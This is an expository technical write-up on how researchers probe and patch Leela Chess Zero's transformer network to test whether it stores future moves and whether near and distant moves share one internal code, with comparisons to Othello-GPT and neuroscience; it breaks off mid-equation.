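# Shared mechanisms for different future moves inside game-playing networks

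## The network, the puzzles and the tools

A neural network that plays a board game looks ahead when it computes something about future moves and uses the result to choose its current move. Most chess engines look ahead with a separate search program that tries continuations one by one. Some networks appear to look ahead a little internally, although they receive a single position and return a move in one pass. The best-studied example is the network inside Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine. A further question is whether such a network handles near and distant future moves with the same internal parts or has separate parts for each distance.

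*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a puzzle in which White's only winning move is to sacrifice a knight on g6. Black has to take it with the h-pawn, because the white queen keeps the black king off g8. The capture opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate. Leela receives only the first position, with the rook still on d4, yet the sacrifice just loses a knight unless the rook later moves to h4.

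The 2024 experiments suggest that the network holds information about the rook move while it scores the knight move. If the winning line were four moves longer, the network might mark the later landing squares just as it marks h4, using the same directions (patterns across the numbers it stores for a square) and the same components to pass the information on. This would be a time-general code. It might instead use different directions or components for each distance into the future, which would be a time-specific code.

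A move here is one turn by one player, which chess players call a half-move or ply. The knight sacrifice is the first move, the capture is the second and the rook's mate is the third, though a chess book would call the sequence a mate in two. The player to move at the start makes the odd-numbered moves, and the opponent makes the even-numbered ones. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) describes Leela as looking "up to seven moves ahead". The seventh move is the player's own fourth, and it comes six moves after the one the network is choosing. The best line of play for both sides is called the principal variation. Each move in it has a source square, where the piece starts, and a target square, where it lands.

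### The network

Leela normally combines its network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations and plays the move it has visited most. The look-ahead experiments examine the network without the search, mainly its policy output, which gives a probability for every legal move. The network, T82-768x15x24h, represents each square with 768 numbers and has 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and about 109 million parameters. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) uses the same network. It is no longer Leela's largest. BT4, the starting point for *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), has 1,024 numbers per square, 32 heads per layer and 191 million parameters.

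Without search, the policy still plays well, though estimates of its strength differ. Jenner and colleagues cite a bot on the chess site Lichess that used a slightly smaller Leela policy and reached ratings above 2600. Sandmann and colleagues ran T82's own policy on Lichess, with some randomness in the opening moves, and recorded ratings between roughly 2100 and 2300.

The T82 policy learned from games that an earlier Leela network, guided by tree search, played against itself. It was trained to reproduce how the search had divided its visits among the moves, so it had to approximate in one pass what the search had found in many. This training encourages look-ahead but doesn't guarantee it, since a large set of pattern-based rules of thumb could also partly reproduce the search's results.

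T82 is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A language model processes a sequence of text fragments, while Leela processes a sequence with one position for each of the board's 64 squares. The input for each square encodes the piece on it, some general facts such as castling rights, and which other squares some type of piece could reach from there in one move. The input labels pieces as the player's or the opponent's, not as white or black, and the board always faces the player to move.

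The network then keeps a running vector of 768 numbers for each square, called the residual stream. Every layer reads these vectors, computes an update and adds it to them. Leela also rescales the vectors after each addition, which complicates some research methods but not the ones below. Because each vector belongs to a square, the question of what the network stores "on h4" has an exact meaning. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) count this among the main advantages of the one-square-per-position design.

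Attention heads move information between squares. For each pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information the receiving square (the query) takes from the sending square (the key). Each head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, for a total of about 1.5 million over all 360 heads. Researchers name a head by layer and number, counting from zero, so L12H12 is head 12 in layer 12 and the last layer is layer 14. Part of each weight comes from a Leela-specific add-on called smolgen, which reads the whole board. Jenner and colleagues mostly set smolgen aside and worked with the combined weights.

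Attention in Leela runs in both directions, so any square can receive information from any other, whereas a fragment of text in a typical language model receives information only from the fragments before it. Leela's sequence also has no slot for the position two moves from now. If the network represents a future move at all, it has to do so on the squares of the present board.

The way Leela scores moves suggests which squares might store information about future moves. After the last layer, two small sub-networks turn each square's vector into a source vector and a target vector. The score for moving a piece from square *a* to square *b* is the dot product of *a*'s source vector and *b*'s target vector. The network discards illegal moves and uses a softmax function to turn the remaining scores into probabilities. Because each score depends on only two squares, information about the rook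 on h4 can raise the score of the knight move only if that information reaches g6 or the knight's source square by the last layer. Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that Leela might store future moves on their own source or target squares too, and they designed their experiments around that guess.

The claim that the network receives only the present position applies to a modified version of Leela. The original takes in the last eight board positions. The experiments needed slightly altered boards, and inventing a plausible altered history for each would have been much harder than altering one board. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained the network a little further, until it behaved the same with or without the history, and found no loss of strength. Cruz also used this modified version.

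### The puzzles

Look-ahead is easiest to detect in positions where rules of thumb fail, so these studies depend heavily on the choice of positions. Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a recorded principal variation of at least three moves. They then filtered the puzzles using Little Demon 2, a much weaker chess network with 390,000 parameters.

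A puzzle had to meet three conditions to be included. First, the weak network had to give no more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the line, which removes puzzles that simple patterns can solve. Second, Leela had to give at least 50% to every one of those moves, because when Leela gets a puzzle wrong, nobody knows which of the many wrong lines to look for inside it. Third, the weak network had to give at least 50% to the opponent's first reply, as a sign that the reply is obvious. Jenner explained in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an interview with Filan (2024), that if the opponent has two good replies, the player's next move depends on which one is played, so there is no longer a single future move to search for. About 22,500 puzzles, 2.5% of the original number, met all three conditions.

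Cruz reused this set for lines of three and five moves, but describes its filter differently. For lines of seven moves, Cruz built a second set with looser rules.

| Condition | Jenner and colleagues | Cruz's account of the same set | Cruz's seven-move set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak network on the player's moves | At most 10% on every one | Under 5% on the first | Up to 20% on the first |
| Leela | At least 50% on every player's move | At least 50% on moves one to three | At least 50% on moves one to three |
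| Weak network on the second move | At least 50% | Over 70% | No condition |
| Number of puzzles | About 22,500 | About 22,000 | About 2,200 |

The preprint and conference versions of the paper by Jenner and colleagues give the same thresholds, so the mismatch is between their paper and Cruz's description. It probably matters little, because Cruz reused the existing puzzles rather than redoing the filtering.

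The looser rules for the seven-move puzzles matter more. They don't require Leela to find the fifth or seventh move when it reaches those positions, or the opponent's replies to be obvious. A faint trace of the seventh move in these puzzles could therefore mean either that the network's look-ahead fades with distance or that the network predicts a different line. The fifth move has a milder version of this problem, because even the stricter filter tests only the opponent's first reply.

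The filter also raises the share of puzzles in which the first and second moves land on the same square, from 47% to 83%. This is probably because many of the remaining puzzles are like the g6 example, where the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it on the square where it landed. A weak network tends to miss moves that give away material, so a filter that keeps the puzzles it misses will keep many sacrifices. An average over the filtered set is therefore mostly an average over sacrifices, and in most of the puzzles an effect on the first move's target square is also an effect on the second's.

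Cruz therefore sorts the puzzles into sets by their pattern of target squares. The first square gets the label 1, and each new square gets the next number. The g6 example (g6, g6, h4) belongs to set 112. A line whose three moves land on three different squares belongs to set 123.

### Patching, ablation and probes

Activation patching tests whether the network's output depends on a particular piece of its internal state. The researcher runs the network on the original puzzle, then on a slightly altered board (the "corrupted" board in the papers), and saves the internal state from the second run. The researcher then runs the original puzzle again, but replaces one piece of the state, such as the vector on h4 after layer 10, with its counterpart from the corrupted board, and lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual. If the probability of the correct first move drops sharply, the replaced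 vector held something the network needed.

Patching can detect only information that differs between the two boards, so the choice of alteration matters a great deal. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidate boards per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece to an empty square. They kept those that pushed Leela's probability for the old best move below 10% while barely changing the weak network's probability for it, and discarded those that made the player's position clearly better. From the remaining boards, they chose the one that least changed the weak network's move probabilities. This selects a small change with large tactical consequences that a weaker player would overlook. In the g6 example, the change is on h6, on the file where the rook gives mate.

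The procedure can miss information about later moves in longer lines. A change that spoils the line at the third move may barely alter the network's information about the fifth move. Patching would then find little on the fifth move's target square, even if that information were there.

The measure of damage is the log odds reduction. If the network gives the correct move probability *p*, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that. Take a move at 50%. Its odds are 1 and its log odds are 0. A reduction of 1.5 brings the log odds to −1.5 and the odds to about 0.22, which is a probability of 18%. The same reduction takes a move from 90% to only about 67%, so a given reduction doesn't correspond to a fixed loss of percentage points. (Cruz's formula subtracts in the other order, so damage comes out negative there, but the graphs show reductions as positive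 numbers.)

Zero ablation is a cruder method that needs no second board. The researcher sets part of the network's computation, even a single attention weight, to zero and measures the damage in the same way. For example, zeroing one weight in L12H12 stops that head from moving information directly from h4 to g6 and leaves its other 4,095 weights unchanged. This can show which squares a head connects, whereas patching the head's whole output shows only that the head matters.

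A probe is a small classifier that the researcher trains to read one fact, such as the target square of the third move, from the network's internal state without changing the network. A linear probe would multiply the 768 numbers for each square by a fixed set of weights, add the products and pick the square with the highest total. The weights define a direction, and the probe picks the right square if that square's vector extends further in that direction than the others do.

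Jenner and colleagues used a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of squares:

score(*y*) = (*U h<sub>y</sub>*) · (*V h<sub>t</sub>*) + *c*

Here *t* is the target square of the first move, which the researcher can take from Leela's own output, and *y* is a candidate for the target square of the third move. The vectors *h<sub>t</sub>* and *h<sub>y</sub>* are the residual stream on those two squares. The learned matrices *U* and *V* each compress 768 numbers to 32, and *c* is a learned constant. The probe's answer is the candidate with the highest score, and a second probe of the same form then finds the source square. This form copies the way an attention head matches a receiving square with a sending one. The direction the probe looks for on *y* therefore depends on what the network has stored on *t*, while the two matrices stay the same across puzzles. Cruz's main text describes the probes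 as linear, but the implementation notes describe bilinear ones.

A flexible enough probe can find patterns in almost anything, so Jenner and colleagues tested theirs on puzzles held back from training and trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. The second probe's accuracy can't come from anything Leela learned. A large gap in accuracy between the two probes shows that the information is present in the trained network, but not that the network uses it. Jenner told Filan that with the probe alone he would be "pretty worried" about any claim about mechanism. The interventions show that the network depends on something stored on h4, but it takes further argument to conclude that this is the rook's future move. Researchers can also use probes to compare future moves at different distances by training a probe on one future move and testing it, unchanged, on another,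 which is known as probe transfer.

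## How to tell one shared mechanism from several separate ones

If a probe trained on the third move also finds the fifth, the network probably marks the two target squares in a similar way. This is one of three things people may mean when they say that a network handles near and distant moves alike, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### Direction, component and response

A shared direction is a shared way of storing moves. For example, the third and fifth moves share a direction if the network marks the square where each will land by shifting that square's vector along the same direction.

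Two moves share a component when the same part of the network processes both. For example, one attention head might copy information to the first move's target square from the target squares of both the third and fifth moves. The head could do this even if the two moves were stored along different directions, because it can read many directions at once. The network could also store both moves along one direction, with one head reading it for the third move and a different head for the fifth.

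A similar response to patching is much weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. Patching the two target squares might hurt performance on the same kinds of puzzles even if the network had a separate mechanism for each distance, because training would have shaped both mechanisms to do the same job.

Cruz writes that Leela processes the third, fifth and seventh moves "similarly" and calls the patterns that L12H12 responds to "time-insensitive". The evidence for "similarly" is mostly responses to patching, and the evidence for "time-insensitive" is ablations of a single head. Cruz trained a separate probe for each future move, so whether the moves share a direction remains an open question.

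### Three codes in two dimensions

When the player's *i*-th move will land on a square, the network adds a mark, *m<sub>i</sub>*, to that square's vector. In a time-general code, *m*<sub>3</sub>, *m*<sub>5</sub> and *m*<sub>7</sub> are the same vector. In a time-specific code, they point in unrelated directions, at right angles in the cleanest case. In a mixed code, *m<sub>i</sub>* = *c* + *t<sub>i</sub>*, where *c* is the content shared by all future moves and *t<sub>i</sub>* is a time marker that changes with how far ahead the move is.

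A purely time-general code loses the order of the moves. If two squares carry the same mark, later layers cannot recover from the marks alone which move comes first. A mixed code keeps the order but uses more directions.

Brain recordings provide examples near both ends of the range. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes an experiment in which monkeys saw three targets in turn and, after a delay, had to look at them in the same order. During the delay, prefrontal activity split into three nearly orthogonal subspaces (sets of directions), one for each place in the sequence. In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) built a planning model on a code of this kind. All its subspaces are active at once, and after each step, the content of each subspace moves to the subspace for one step sooner. They also trained recurrent networks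 on planning tasks with changing rewards, and these networks learned the same arrangement, so a time-specific code is a realistic possibility for a network that plans.

*Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports the opposite arrangement for a simpler memory task. The directions separating high tones from low ones were roughly parallel for the first and second tones of a pair, so a single decision boundary could classify both.

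An invented example shows how the three codes differ under a probe. Imagine a network that stores only two numbers per square. An ordinary square holds (0, 0), a future target square holds a mark of length 2, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 shifts each number. The probe receives one target square and one ordinary square and picks the one that extends further along the probe's direction. Guessing gives 50%. (Statisticians call this accuracy the AUROC.)

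With noise like this, the best probe for a mark points in the same direction as the mark. If the angle between the probe and another mark is *θ*, the gap between the two squares' scores averages 2 cos *θ*, with a standard deviation of √2. The accuracy is then Φ(√2 cos *θ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the table, "3 → 5" means a probe trained on the third move and tested on the fifth.

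| Code (invented numbers) | Third move's mark | Fifth move's mark | 3 → 3 | 3 → 5 | 5 → 3 | 5 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-general | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 92% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Time-specific | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 92% | 50% | 50% | 92% |
| Mixed | (1.73, 1) | (1.73, −1) | 92% | 76% | 76% | 92% |

Each row of percentages is a small transfer matrix. The 3 → 3 and 5 → 5 entries, where each probe is tested on the move it was trained on, are identical for all three codes, so they can't distinguish the codes however accurate the probes are. Only the entries where the training and test moves differ can distinguish them.

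Neuroscientists use similar matrices, though usually to compare different moments of recording rather than different distances into the future. *All spectral frequencies of neural activity reveal semantic representation* explains that a researcher can conclude that two moments have different codes only if each probe succeeds on its own moment and fails on the other. If the fifth-move probe failed even on the fifth move, its failure on the third would mean little. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains that this test differs from ordinary held-out testing because the probe has to generalise to a condition absent from its training as well as to new examples.

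In real puzzles, the marks for the third and fifth moves are on the board at the same time, and a probe for Leela chooses among 64 squares. Under the mixed code above, the third-move probe gives the third move's square an average score of 2, the fifth move's square 1 and ordinary squares 0. A researcher who used it to find the fifth move's square would usually get the third's, and might record a failure even though the probe ranks the fifth move's square above most others. Removing the third move's square from the candidates, or scoring by rank, avoids this mistake.

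A further probe can test for the marker of time directly by predicting which of the two marked squares belongs to the third move. In the invented example, its accuracy would be 50% for the time-general code, 92% for the mixed code and 98% for the time-specific one.

### Angles, removal and ablation

A researcher can also compare the probes' directions without testing the probes on new data. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) works out the simplest case, in which a probe is trained to tell squares from circles on red shapes and then tested on blue ones. How well it transfers depends on the cosine of the angle between the two colours' shape directions. A cosine of 1 means the direction is fully shared, 0 means no transfer, and a negative cosine means the probe points the wrong way for blue shapes.

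Interpreting the cosine between two probes requires knowing what size to expect by chance. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.2 between two probes would be well above chance even though they are 78 degrees apart.

The plain cosine can also mislead, because it gives equal weight to directions in which the network's vectors hardly vary. A probe's weights there are mostly noise and barely affect its answers. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

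cos<sub>Σ</sub>(*u*, *v*) = *u*ᵀΣ*v* / (√(*u*ᵀΣ*u*) · √(*v*ᵀΣ*v*))

Across several language models and 24 datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for at least 93% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the plain cosine accounted for as little as 6%. The probes were yes-or-no with balanced classes, and the relation was weaker in simulations that included very unequal classes. A chess probe for one square in 64 has very unequal classes, so the weighted cosine is a better guide than the plain one but can't replace the transfer test.

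In the bilinear probes that Jenner and colleagues used, the direction changes from puzzle to puzzle, so there is no single direction to compare. The matrices *U* and *V* also aren't unique, because multiplying *U* by any invertible matrix and adjusting *V* to compensate leaves every score unchanged. Two probes that give identical scores could therefore have very different matrices.

It makes more sense to compare the product *U*ᵀ*V*, or the 32-dimensional subspaces that the probes read. The standard measure for subspaces is a set of principal angles, the first of which is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation* compares such angles with chance. Doing the same for Leela would matter a lot, because two random 32-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have a smallest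 angle of roughly 67 degrees, so an angle of that size would not be evidence of sharing.

Researchers can follow comparison with removal. They take the unit direction *d* that a probe found for the third move and delete it from every square's vector, replacing *h* with *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*. They can then train a new probe for the fifth move to see whether information about that move is gone, or let the network finish its computation to see whether it chooses a worse first move in puzzles that depend on the fifth.

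In the invented example, a new fifth-move probe would score 50% after the removal if the code were time-general, 92% if it were time-specific, and 89% if it were mixed. The mixed score stays high because the fifth move's mark extends well outside the deleted direction. Removal can therefore make a mixed code look almost time-specific, but the transfer score of 76% shows the overlap.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent whether a statement is true, and used removal to separate general directions from specific ones. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as empirical or fictional, worked well on the other four but scored only about 0.55 AUROC on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to please the user. A single probe trained on all the kinds did well on all of them. They conclude that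 a general direction exists even though the separately trained probes failed to find it.

A jointly trained probe can succeed even without a shared mechanism. In the invented time-specific code, a probe that points halfway between the two marks scores 84% on both moves, though the marks have nothing in common. The removal experiment is more informative. After deleting four directions that worked across all kinds of truth, the researchers could still train probes that did well on one kind and fell towards chance on the others. General and specific directions existed together, as they would in a mixed code.

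In the same study, pushing the model's state along the specific directions made it more confident in correct answers relative to wrong ones, while pushing along the general direction made performance slightly worse. A chess network could likewise contain a direction common to all future moves but make little use of it, which is a reason to check what the network does with a shared direction.

Researchers can use zero ablation to test whether different future moves share a component. They switch off one head in puzzles whose important later move is the third, the fifth or the seventh, and compare the damage. They also need to switch off other heads as a baseline, because losing a head that every position depends on would do damage at every distance. A more precise test zeroes only the attention weight from the later move's target square to the first move's target, and uses weights from similar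 squares that play no part in the line as a control.

### Othello-GPT: a code that seemed to change every turn

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without ever receiving the board. In Othello, a move can turn over the opponent's discs, so the colour on a square may change many times. Earlier work found that nonlinear probes could recover the board from the network's internal state, but linear probes did badly.

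Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify the state of each square and changed only the labels. Accuracy was about 75% when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", and rose to as much as 99.6% when they were "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move. Always guessing the most likely state of each square at that point in the game gave 61.8%.

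The old labels failed because the two players alternate. When Black is to move, a black disc is "mine" and the network shifts its state along some direction *d*. On the next turn the same disc is "yours", and the shift is along −*d*. A linear probe for "black" trained on all turns therefore gets contradictory examples, which largely cancel.

In an earlier write-up, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda trained separate probes on the odd and even turns. Each was nearly perfect on its own turns. Their directions were almost exact negations of each other, and each probe worked fairly well on the other's turns once its output was flipped. What looks like a time-dependent code under the labels "black" and "white" is one constant code when the pieces are labelled "mine" and "yours".

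The network also uses the direction. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the network's internal state to flip a disc, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors across 1,000 test positions, compared with 2.72 without the change. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models had learned very similar board features.

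All of this concerns the current board. Othello-GPT learned from random legal games, so its training didn't reward good moves or looking ahead, and the "time" in the example is the turn at which the network makes its prediction. The result applies to future moves only as a caution about labels, because a transfer score well below chance may come from a shared direction with its sign reversed. This particular reversal shouldn't arise among the third, fifth and seventh moves, since they all belong to the same player. It could arise when a researcher tests a third-move probe on the opponent's second or fourth move.

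### How the tests go wrong

Correlated labels can make separate codes look shared. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates this with a representation that lacks the probe's target concept. The probe's accuracy was about 50% when the concept was uncorrelated with a feature that the representation did contain, and it rose as the correlation increased.

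In chess, the third and fifth moves may land on the same square. If they did so in 20% of the puzzles, a probe that read only the third move's square would correctly predict the fifth's 20% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. Using one of Cruz's puzzle sets in which the two squares always differ, such as 11234, would remove this overlap but not subtler correlations. For example, both moves may tend to land near the enemy king, and a probe for "near the king" would then transfer well from one move to the other.

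The opposite error is to mistake one code for two because the probes had different training data. A probe trained on 2,200 seven-move puzzles will have a noisier direction than one trained on 22,000 shorter puzzles, and noise alone widens the angle between them. A sensible check is to train two probes for the same move on separate halves of the data. If their cosine is only 0.6, then a cosine of 0.5 between the third-move and fifth-move probes is close to the highest we could expect, even if the moves share a code.

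A fixed threshold can have a similar effect. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer to solve Sudoku and used probes to read which digits were already present in each row, column and box. Probes trained at the start of a solution seemed to fail as the grid filled up, with accuracy falling towards zero. But their AUROC stayed at 1.0 in the middle layers, so the probe directions there still separated present digits from absent ones perfectly, and only the cut-off was wrong for a fuller grid.

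Differences in scale also matter. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) moved probes between two visual styles in an image network. The raw predictions were far worse than always guessing the average, but their correlation with the right answers was 0.38 in one direction of transfer and 0.53 in the other. The same procedure on networks with random weights gave correlations below 0.1.

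A probe may also learn the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a check for this. For a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. They call the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about the language model.

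Bilinear probes, the type used on Leela, fell in between when tested on linking words in a sentence. With default settings, they scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a gap (selectivity) of only 6.6 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, widened the gap to 16.7 points. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The probe on the language model's first layer was slightly more accurate on word classes than the probe on the second, but the second layer's probe was more selective.

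A control task for chess could assign a random "answer" square to each possible target square of the first move. The probe would then have to memorise 64 pairs, and its score would show how much it can achieve just by recognising which square it is reading. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for positions along a language model's chain of reasoning. It also uses a second control, which shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. In chess, this would mean shuffling the labels among puzzles with the same first target square.

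*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this design. A control task is best solved by pure memorisation, so it may have little in common with the real task, where "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. A good selectivity score therefore rules out memorisation of individual words or squares, but not other shortcuts.

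Comparing the network with a random-weight copy controls for some of those shortcuts. To test for sharing, the researcher should compute the whole transfer matrix on the random copy, not just the entries where the training and test moves match. Even then, the random copy may be a weak baseline. In Othello, the probe on a random network scored about 35%, far below the 61.8% from guessing each square's most likely state.

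### Two other explanations for apparent sharing

A transfer matrix could pass all these checks and still have a mundane explanation. A transformer applies the same learned weights to every square, apart from smolgen's contribution to attention in Leela. If the network computes that a rook could give a strong check from h4, it uses the same weights whether best play reaches that check on the third move or the fifth, and the computation may leave the same trace on h4 in both cases. A probe for that trace would transfer well even if the network had learned nothing about future moves in general.

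Shared weights make a shared code likely but don't guarantee it. The network can still mark the squares differently if the information that reaches them differs, for example if two captures have to happen before one check and four before another. Sharing is even more likely by default for heads, because every head operates on all 64 squares and is therefore available for moves at every distance even before training. Stronger evidence would be a head that carried information from the fifth move's target to the first move's target and ignored other squares from which a similar piece could give a similar check.

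These decoys can also test the probes. For each puzzle, the researcher picks a square where the same type of piece could make a similar-looking move that isn't part of the winning line. If the third-move probe scores these squares as highly as real fifth-move targets, it is detecting a local pattern.

Directions can also partly overlap because they share local components, as in the Sudoku network. Kniazev and Fijalkow compared the directions for "this digit can still go in this cell" across cells. The average cosine was about 0.33 for two cells that shared one unit (a row, column or box) and about 0.65 for cells that shared two. Each cell belongs to three units, so a direction built from three equal, independent parts would give 1/3 and 2/3. A cosine of 0.5 between the third-move and fifth-move directions might similarly come from a shared component such as "next to the king", even if neither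 direction contains a marker of time.

The other explanation is that the network might simply flag every square that matters, and later layers gather information from those squares. Third-move and fifth-move targets would both carry the flag, so probes would transfer between them and patching either square would disrupt the network's output. But the flag would not encode which piece arrives there, who moves it or when.

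Adding the opponent's moves to the transfer matrix would help distinguish a general flag from a code for the player's own moves. If the third-move probe finds the fourth move's target as easily as the fifth's, a general flag becomes more plausible. Squares from a good line that the network rejects would also help make this distinction.

A test of the move's source square would be harder to pass with only a flag. The researcher trains a probe to find where the third move starts, given where it lands, and applies it unchanged to the fifth move. A flag on h4 doesn't show whether the piece moving there is a rook on d4 or a queen on e1. But Leela's input lists the squares that a piece could reach from each square in one move, so the probe's success would count as evidence of a stored move only if it did much better on the trained network than on a random copy.

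## The third move: the mechanism first found in Leela

Jenner and colleagues studied only the third move, so their results alone can't show whether Leela reuses anything for the fifth or seventh move. They do identify the parts it could reuse, and Cruz later compared longer lines with those parts.

### Patching one square at a time

The researchers patched the vector of one square after one layer at a time, covering every square and layer, and averaged the resulting damage over the puzzles. In the early layers, the altered square has the largest effect, because the two boards differ only there and the difference has not yet spread. In the late layers, the first move's target square has the largest effect, because the network computes the move's final score from it. Both results follow from the architecture. Unexpectedly, the third move's target square also has a large effect in the middle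 layers. In the g6 puzzle, the largest effect passes from h6, the altered square, to h4, where the rook gives mate on the third move, and then to g6, where the knight lands on the first move.

After layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%, or from 90% to 58%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than these three. Those maxima averaged 0.55, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 37%. This effect is much smaller, even though choosing the largest of 61 effects in each puzzle favours the comparison squares.

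The patch replaces whatever the network computed differently on h4 once the piece on h6 changed. Presumably this includes whether a rook on h4 would give mate, which the network could compute without marking h4 as the rook's future square. (A commenter on Jenner's online post about the paper objected that memorised multi-move patterns would need the same information.)

The target square of the second move has no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it differs from the first move's target. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the opponent's reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or because hiding the best reply from the network wouldn't make the first move look any worse. They don't know why the network seems to store so much more on target squares than on source squares.

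The effects vary a lot between puzzles, which the averages don't show. Jenner told Filan that the effects are usually large where they appear, but that some puzzles show none, even after all the filtering. In a comment on the online post about this work, Jenner added an informal observation that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions.

### One attention weight in L12H12

Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn to find out what carries the information from h4 to the knight's squares. Patching L12H12 had by far the largest average effect on the first move.

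One of this head's 4,096 weights sets how much information the first move's target square receives from the third move's target square. This weight is the largest in 29.8% of the puzzles. If the largest weight fell on a random pair of squares, that would happen in about 0.02% of puzzles.

Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero and keeping this one did much less damage. The researchers sorted the puzzles by effect size separately for each intervention before comparing the two curves, so the comparison doesn't show in how many individual puzzles the single weight mattered more than the rest. The effect is still striking for a change to one number out of about 1.5 million. It also fits the patching results, in which the third move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first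 move's target matters most after layer 12.

Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", meaning from later moves in the line to earlier ones. Inside the network, the information passes from one square to another during layer 12.

In nearly 90% of the puzzles, removing the weight causes a drop of less than 1.5. The third move may matter less in those puzzles, or the information may also pass through other parts of the network. The researchers thought that other heads might do the same job, and later work on the third move found at least one, L13H3.

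Leela's value output, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, depends on much the same parts of the network as its move output. When Jenner and colleagues measured the log odds of a win instead of the log odds of the correct move, the patching and ablation results looked similar, and disrupting L12H12 lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49. The only new finding was that L14H3, a head in the last layer, seems very important to the value output. Since the two outputs share only the main body of the network, the mechanism must be there, not in the small sub-networks that score moves.

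All the published experiments follow a single line of play. Jenner told Filan about an informal test on a few puzzles in which either of two moves could start the mating sequence. Interfering with one of the moves left the network's evaluation high, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined. This would make sense if the network rated the position highly as long as either line worked. The team found it hard to collect enough such puzzles automatically and never turned the test into a proper experiment.

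### Heads that follow the pieces

Knowing that a rook can reach h4 helps only if the network also works out what the rook would do there. Many of Leela's attention heads have patterns that look like the legal moves of one type of piece. A "knight head", for instance, mostly connects squares a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues inspected the patterns by hand and found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. They found only a handful of queen heads and suspect that the network handles queens mainly with the rook and bishop heads.

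To test whether these heads work out the consequences of the third move, the researchers blocked the information leaving its target square. If the third move is a rook move from d4 to h4, they take all 29 rook heads and set to zero every weight that sends information out of h4, except the weight that sends it to d4. The exception lets the network go on representing the move itself while losing what follows from it. They used only puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move, so that there was something to work out. (The g6 puzzle ends in mate on the third move, so it illustrates the method but falls outside this test.)

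The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other piece types or blocking a random square had little effect.

The 60% is much larger than the 10% for L12H12, but it also comes from a far larger intervention. The researchers removed 63 weights in each of 29 rook heads, or 1,827 weights in total, instead of one. The random-square comparison controls for the size of the intervention but not for the importance of the square, since the target of a winning move is likely to be a busy square anyway. A stricter control would block a square that matters in the position but plays no part in the line.

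The piece-movement heads are also relevant to reuse. Heads that trace where a rook can go from its current square also seem to trace where it could go from a square it hasn't reached yet. Their patterns depend on the type of piece and not on the number of the move, so the same heads could work equally well after the fifth move, though this experiment didn't test whether they do.

### Reading the third move with a probe

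The bilinear probe copies the way L12H12 matches squares. Leaving aside a scaling factor and the contribution of smolgen, the head's attention score for the pair of target squares is

(*W<sub>K</sub> h*<sub>t₃</sub>) · (*W<sub>Q</sub> h*<sub>t₁</sub>)

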